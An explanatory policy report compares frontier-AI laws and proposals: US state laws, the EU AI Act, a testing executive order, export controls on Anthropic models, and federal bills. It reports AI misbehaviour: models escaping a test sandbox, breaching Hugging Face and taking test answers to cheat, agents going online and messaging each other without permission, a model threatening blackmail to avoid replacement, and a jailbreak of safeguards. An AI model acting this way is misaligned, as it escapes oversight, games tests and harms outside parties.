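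Industry groups opposed this audit requirement. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). That objection is weak for now because companies with less than $500 million in revenue need no audit, though Kudon expects more companies to pass that threshold as the industry grows. TechNet made the better argument that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that his next-door neighbour could qualify as an auditor. Legislators then required auditors to demonstrate competence, which addresses Curran's complaint but leaves TechNet's objection unresolved.

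The audit checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything its framework promised, have the auditor confirm it, and still release a risky model. Wisor wants outside experts to judge the models themselves. (Dougherty also reports that New York requires one audit and that the Illinois law covers damage above $1 million. The amended New York text has no audit, and the Illinois figure is $1 billion.)

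AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing a particular biology test into a statute, but a less persuasive one for letting each developer decide what counts as dangerous.

### The EU's duty to evaluate

The AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives the details, and a provider that doesn't follow it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

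The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets long in advance, this deadline can fall before training ends.

EU fines are much higher than American ones, but the EU's maximum for breaking its frontier-model rules is less than half its maximum for breaking the ban on sexual image systems. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for failing to test a model's dangerous abilities, and up to €700 million for selling a product that undresses people in images.

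### Working out the compute threshold

Developers estimate the operations needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

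A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is 20% above the line in the US state laws. With 30 trillion tokens the same model would need 9 × 10^25 and would fall just below it. But the state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so another 2 × 10^25 operations at that stage would take the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

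The result also depends on a model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. That is below the American threshold but above the European one, which is ten times lower, at 10^25 (DLA Piper, 2025). In the EU, passing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

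Kudon warned that small companies building on large open models could end up above the computing-power threshold. The California and New York laws mostly rule this out, because they define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A studio that fine-tunes a downloaded model for 1% of the original cost has not used that much. The Illinois definition lacks those words, so Kudon's worry has slightly more basis there, but a studio that only fine-tunes a model would still not easily fit the ordinary meaning of training a frontier model.

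A more serious weakness is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's output and gets similar abilities with much less computation. The RAISE Act as first signed by the governor covered some distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended Act has no such rule. California's legislature acknowledged the general problem when it found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

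### How far below the line an image generator falls

The image model Stable Diffusion is unusually well documented. The model card for its first version reports 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision that developers usually choose, so the upper limit is

150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

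That is about 1/600 of the US line and 1/60 of the EU line. Chips rarely run at more than a third to a half of their maximum speed, so the real figure was probably at most 1/1,200 of the US line. To reach 10^26 operations, a developer would need to run 10,000 of these chips at full speed for about a year.

Newer image models use more computation, but people were already making convincing fake nudes with models of this size. A legislature would have to lower its compute threshold about a thousandfold to cover these models, and the law would then also cover many harmless models from universities and small companies.

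Even an image generator above the compute threshold would have few duties relevant to sexual deepfakes. Some frontier chatbots also generate images, and the laboratories that train them are frontier developers. But the state laws only require those laboratories to manage catastrophic risk, which does not include a fake nude of a classmate, so a framework that never mentions sexual images can comply. The EU definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, which makes it easier to argue that such images are covered. In both the US and the EU, the practical protection against deepfakes comes from rules without a compute threshold, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU ban.

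### California: a veto and an expert report

SB 53 began with the failure of another bill. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and made developers adopt safety protocols before training any model that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed with its goals but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports. (Some news pages now carry a 2024 story about SB 1047 with a date in December 2026. The bill has not come back.)

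Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. SB 53 implements the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law's findings cite the report and testimony from hearings. The findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible, but don't name any incident.

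The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 mentions real events, but only to illustrate a long list of risks. It describes an experiment in which researchers secretly had chatbots interact with Reddit users, and a footnote cites an article about the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. SB 53 would have done nothing about either event, so these mentions don't make it a reactive law.

Its evidence on catastrophic risk comes mostly from experiments:

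- Students in a class at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.
- Researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons.
- In a test scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

Nobody was hurt in any of these cases. The legislature acted on test results and forecasts. According to the analysis, early rules may prove useless, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

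Few legislators opposed the bill, which passed the Senate 37 to 0 at an early stage. But the legislature narrowed it considerably, removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

### New York: a bill rewritten to match California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the negotiators replaced much of the text with California's.

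The original Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits this ban, as well as the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The negotiators also lowered the fines, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

There is no sign of an incident in this history. The amended findings repeat California's almost word for word, including the concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". The Act changed between June and March because of bargaining with the governor and the wish to match another state.

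### Illinois: did Mythos help?

Illinois is the most plausible case of a reaction. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company said it could not release it to the public. The House then passed the bill unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The bill's text is older than these dates suggest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* later replaced everything after the opening words, so the bill's January 2025 number doesn't show when the current text was written. Earlier bills from the same legislators are better evidence. On February 3, 2026, before the Mythos announcement, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It copies California's law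 so closely that one clause still refers to incident reports to "the State of California".

The later additions also have earlier models.

| Feature of SB 315 | Earlier text | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, catastrophic risk, safety framework | California's SB 53, then Illinois's SB 3312 | September 2025 and February 2026 |
| 72-hour reports, disclosure statements, penalties up to $3 million | Amendment to New York's RAISE Act | January 2026 |
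| Third-party audits | Edly-Allen's SB 3261 | February 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) shows that Edly-Allen filed the audit proposal on the same day as SB 3312. Representative Daniel Didech, SB 315's later House sponsor, had a bill with the same summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The Mythos announcement therefore did not cause SB 315, and none of the bill's main duties seem to have come from it.

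Whether Mythos helped the bill pass is harder to establish. Didech alluded to the model at the signing, along with an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility. These are specific events, but a speech made after the votes is weak evidence of why legislators voted as they did. Edly-Allen described the law at the time as a safeguard "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

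The large majority also has simpler explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and OpenAI openly wanted the big states to agree on one standard while Congress did nothing. California's Senate had approved a similar bill with no votes against it, months before Mythos was publicly known. In the week of the Senate vote, amendments postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, which legislators alarmed by a particular model would be unlikely to do. Mythos may have made it harder to argue that the danger was imaginary, but the bill would probably have passed anyway.

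### The EU: a product launch

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments began drafting such rules in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They included rules for general-purpose systems in the position they adopted six days after the release.

The stricter rules came afterwards. The European Parliament proposed duties for developers of foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the category of systemic risk, with its compute threshold, that December. ChatGPT very likely explains much of this, probably including the systemic-risk tier, because it showed legislators how quickly a single model could spread into thousands of products. But the release of a popular chatbot was not a harmful incident, and the Act's recitals don't give it as the reason for the rules, so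 the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not meet the test for a reactive law.

### California's verifiers and auditors

Two California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check AI systems. Neither appears to require anything of model developers.

SB 813 is about independent verifiers, private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, it let developers apply to such a body for certification. They did not have to apply, but those that obtained certification gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries.

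AB 1405 regulates auditors. AI auditors must join a California register before they carry out audits required by state law, and must follow rules on conduct and independence. The law doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. Adam's Law requires operators of companion chatbots to do so, so registered auditors will audit children's chatbots. SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to commission audits, because legislators removed that requirement in 2025. If California later copies Illinois's audit requirement, the register could address TechNet's complaint about unqualified and unregulated auditors.

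### The five questions

SB 1047 would have applied earlier in a model's life cycle than any of the state laws that passed.

| Question | The three state laws | EU systemic-risk rules | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the model developer in that role? | Yes | Yes, if it puts the model on the EU market | Yes |
| Does it apply during training? | Partly, through rules on unreleased weights, internal use and registration | Yes, notification can fall due before training ends | Yes, with safety protocols before training starts |
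| Does it require evaluation before release? | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Yes | Yes |
| Does it use a compute or capability threshold? | Compute, with capability thresholds that the developer sets | Compute, or designation by the Commission | Compute and cost |
| Does it address catastrophic harm? | Yes | Yes, among other large-scale harms | Yes |

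## Claude Mythos and the US order on pre-release testing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, with almost no human guidance, it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security.

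Anthropic reported that the model could find such flaws, not that anyone had used it in an attack. But hospitals, banks and power grids run on software with flaws like these, and attackers had previously needed rare expertise to find them. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread to less careful developers, and it was already discussing the model with US officials.

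Eight weeks later, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release.

### Did Mythos prompt the order?

Most commentators think Mythos helped prompt the order. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls models like Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the catalyst for a change of course by an administration that had revoked the previous president's AI order on its first day. The order's content also suggests this, because the only ability it tells agencies to measure is the one Mythos had just demonstrated.

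The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no model or event. Its opening section says only that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", which is not enough to meet the test for a reactive law. The order's link to Mythos is still stronger than that of the Illinois law, whose main provisions existed before the announcement.

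### How the review is supposed to work

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The government tests a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
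4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The 30 days end on the date of the planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a laboratory plans to give partners a model on September 1 and everyone else on October 1, the government's window opens no earlier than August 2.

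According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed up to 90 days over concerns that it would stifle innovation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would also have made the review mandatory, but section 3(c) of the final version states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

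### Measuring ability instead of computing power

The three state laws on frontier models use a compute threshold, whereas the order relies on tests of what a model can do. Suppose a laboratory distils a small model that is as good as Mythos at breaking into networks, using a hundredth of the computation in the states' definition. The state laws would not apply to it, but the NSA could designate it as covered. An enormous model that was useless for hacking would fall under the state laws but not the order.

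A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than a computation threshold, but developers find it harder to plan around. A company can calculate how much computation a training run will use before starting it, but can't get a test score until it has a model to test. The order's benchmark is also secret, so companies can't run the test themselves. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask the government about models still under development.

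The benchmark also covers a narrower subject than the state laws do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but lacked hacking ability would not qualify under the order's text.

The finished framework may define covered models differently. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. This definition excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exclusion is odd from a security standpoint, since a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already copied. The reason may be practical, as some of the leading open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means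 for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models.

### What has happened under the framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, and it briefed companies the next day. It has not published the document. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios reported in September that attendees at the briefing could not photograph the final text, which has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

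The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to make the government release the framework (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The government responded with 132 pages, almost all redacted, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). By early November it had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

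As a result, the public doesn't know how many models companies have submitted since August, how many met the threshold, or whether a review delayed any release. Test results are also hard to find. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

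The clearest case of a delay came before the framework existed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed but said that such reviews were not sustainable.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

By June, Anthropic had two newer models with the same underlying abilities. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, was for the general public. Amazon told officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model without a licence. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice,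 so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commerce Department did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Required a licence for any foreign national's access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Anthropic disabled both models worldwide |
| June 26 | Exempted approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 |
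| June 30 | Withdrew the licence requirement for both models | Fable 5 returned on July 1 |

The order signed ten days earlier gave the department no power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two older legal authorities. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A related regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

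Letters that privately tell one company it needs a licence are fairly routine in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown identifies several weak points in the letter's legal basis. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls within days, apparently before any court ruled on the argument.

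The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the Free Press Journal. The filter is equally consistent with the government having found a real problem and with Anthropic having fixed a trivial one to get its products back.

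DW reports that the letter lifting the controls cites Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

### Is the review compulsory in practice?

Critics from different political camps think the review is voluntary only on paper. Protect Democracy calls it part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained to Semafor of a "de facto licensing regime". The events of June are the best evidence for this view. A company that declines a 30-day review now knows that the government can take its best product off the market in an evening. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week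 government standoff* that another shutdown would have been especially costly for Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Section 3(c) protects companies less than it appears to. It provides only that *this section* of the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement under the 2018 statute without contradicting the order.

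However, laboratories' participation doesn't prove that anyone forced them to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to submit models to CAISI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had done so before Trump signed the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI wants such tests to be mandatory. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Cooperation also didn't protect Anthropic, which had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

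The pressure is also uneven. Developers of open models are outside the framework, and firms with less advanced systems will probably be left out too. Review is probably close to compulsory for the few laboratories with the most capable closed models. The order itself contains no penalty for refusing, so the pressure on them comes from the Commerce Department's export powers and their wish to stay on good terms with the government.

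### Why an executive order is weaker evidence than a statute

All the deadlines in the order apply to federal agencies, and a laboratory could ignore the order completely without violating it. Section 5 also prevents outsiders from using the order to sue the government if agencies test models badly or not at all.

A president can revoke an executive order alone and without notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the testing order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025. Repealing California's SB 53 would normally require a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. Bills to make federal testing a legal requirement were still proposals when the Congressional Research Service wrote its report in July.

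The export controls did rest on a statute and bind a company, but Congress passed that statute in 2018, years before Mythos, so it is not an example of reactive lawmaking. The June directive was an official's decision about two products of one company. It lasted 18 days and does not give other developers a rule to follow. It does show that the government can already use older laws against a model developer in an emergency, if the courts accept its reading of them.

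### The five questions

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | The June export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the model developer in that role? | No, it invites developers to take part | Yes, but only Anthropic, and only for sharing two models |
| Does it apply during training? | No, though a developer can ask about a model under development | No, but they restricted foreign employees' access inside the company |
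| Does it require evaluation before release? | No, it offers evaluation | No |
| Does it use a compute or capability threshold? | Yes, a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | No, they named two models |
| Does it address catastrophic harm? | Partly, through large cyberattacks, but it sets no minimum level of harm | Partly, through the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models |

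## The Hugging Face breach and the measures that followed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a well-known hub for AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, with some of their safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI (2026), the models left the test environment, got onto the internet and took the test's answers from Hugging Face's production database. They seem to have been trying to cheat on the test.

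OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to its existing model GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the test, during training runs in May and June, agents running on new research models accessed the internet and left each other messages, though OpenAI had permitted neither in many of those runs. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during one training run.

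Unlike the deepfake and chatbot cases, the breach involved no user or customer. Nobody had offered the research model to the public, so it had no deployer or distributor. OpenAI was acting only as a model developer, and Hugging Face, usually a distributor, was the victim. Only a rule that applied during training or testing could have made much difference.

### Which bills came before the breach

Two bills on frontier models reached the House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but both had been drafted before OpenAI disclosed anything.

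Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach and to the June shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a drafting stamp of July 13, and Hugging Face did not report an intrusion until July 16, so the drafters almost certainly did not know about the breach.

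The June shutdown is more likely to have prompted the bill. It ended two weeks before the date on the draft, and the sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to bring it about. Their bill would give the government an explicit power to impose such a shutdown.

The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They had published most of its ideas before the breach, in a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4 called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft already required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. When the sponsors introduced the new bill, one of them, Erin Houchin, cited the breach as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind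 closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the bill most clearly linked to the breach, and also the mildest. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on September 9 and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI launching cyberattacks without anyone noticing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would ask the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Such guidelines would mainly help companies that use agents and would not oblige a laboratory to contain a model it was still training.

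Two stricter proposals appeared in the first days of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. It is hard to attribute either proposal to the breach alone, because by then several other incidents had occurred, AI executives had publicly called for a slower pace, and AI had been a major issue in an election.

### Which companies the bills would cover

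The Kill Switch Act mainly regulates deployers, although its sponsors describe it as a law for developers. It covers a company only if the company operates a covered system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Act could therefore impose duties on a large company that ran its service on somebody else's model, but it would impose none on a laboratory that trained a model and only licensed the weights.

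The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current US cloud prices. Because the threshold is in dollars, the amount of computing it represents changes with the market price. If an hour on an AI chip costs $2, the threshold is 50 million hours. If the price falls to $1, it rises to 100 million hours, and a model that took 70 million hours could fall outside the law even though the law hasn't changed. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year.

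The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same line as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and does bind model developers as developers. Its duties increase with a company's size over the previous 36 months:

| Tier in the July version | Size | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Transparency report for each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
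| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Public safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Because the bill counts what a company spends, it covers some laboratories that the state laws treat leniently. A laboratory with $100 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in development costs would be a large developer under the bill but not in California, where the threshold is $500 million in revenue. A laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside the upper tiers.

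The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if powerful computing becomes common. But not being able to lower it is a weakness, because if distillation gave smaller models dangerous abilities, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### What the bills would require during training and testing

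The safety framework in the FRONTIER Act resembles the one in the state laws. The main difference is that federal regulations would set minimum requirements for it, whereas the states let developers decide how strict to make it.

For the largest companies, the bill adds an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would have access to unredacted records at any time and judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That goes further than the Illinois audit, which covers only compliance.

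The bill is much less clear about what counts as acceptable. A model's expected benefits have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a company might expect a model to speed up drug discovery but see a small chance that someone will use it to disable a power grid. The verifier would have to compare two very uncertain estimates, and an optimistic forecast of the benefits could justify a good deal of danger.

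The verifier would have some reason to be strict. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with the two December proposals. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models, which would have to meet government safety standards.

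Timing is the more important difference between the two. By this description, the MONITOR Act makes approval a condition of release. The SAFE draft would require tests before even internal deployment, so it would also cover models that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. Computing power would presumably count as an input. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No statute described so far regulates training this extensively.

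Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban the development of superintelligence. In September they announced a bill that would define superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. The ban would restrict training based on the capabilities of the resulting model, so it would be hard to apply before there is a model to test.

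### Who could stop a model

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can halt or block a model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody has to | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee on November 26 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with outside verifiers for the largest | Secretary of Commerce | July version in a House committee in September; revision outlined on November 19 |
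| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody has to | Nobody | Announced on September 9, not yet introduced a week later |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A new Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft, early December |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system, cut off users or shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident", which includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. Those thresholds are far lower than the ones in the frontier-model laws.

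A company that objected to an order could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the objection would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act protects companies more. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce would need a written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending, to issue an order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would need fresh evidence to renew it. The government would have to justify its decision at a hearing. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation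 per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

An order under the July version could suspend a model's development as well as its sale. This makes the July version one of the few proposals that would let an official stop a training run. An outside verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

This would also become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would rule out some repeats of the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, but perhaps not all, because the Commerce Department could argue that the risk it cited then, use by foreign military intelligence, is a separate ground for restricting a model.

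In October, Anthropic showed legislators its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, because it lost two products overnight in June, but requiring a judge's approval would also protect its competitors from a politically motivated order. However, going to court could take too long if a model is already attacking other computers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

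### The breach under each bill

The state laws on frontier models would generally not have required OpenAI to report a break-in like the Hugging Face breach.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach either. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

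The bill might still have applied to OpenAI, though. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs, so a regulator could argue that the attack on Hugging Face took place outside the test. OpenAI also offered one of the models involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers. But the misbehaviour in May and June, which offered the best opportunity to prevent the breach, involved only research models that nobody outside the company could use. The bill would probably not have applied to that stage, although its sponsors promote it as a response to the breach.

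The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose, because testers often try to provoke a model into resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. The drafters apparently did not consider that a test could harm an outsider. They had no example of this when they wrote the July 13 text, but the sponsors kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill ten days later.

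The FRONTIER Act fits better because it requires developers to report "loss of control" of a frontier model even if no one is killed or injured. The break-in would very likely count if the models involved had used enough computing power. Agents getting online without permission in May might count too, though the bill does not define "loss of control." An order to stop the model would have been harder to justify. The secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill measures by the same casualty and dollar thresholds as the state laws, and the agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

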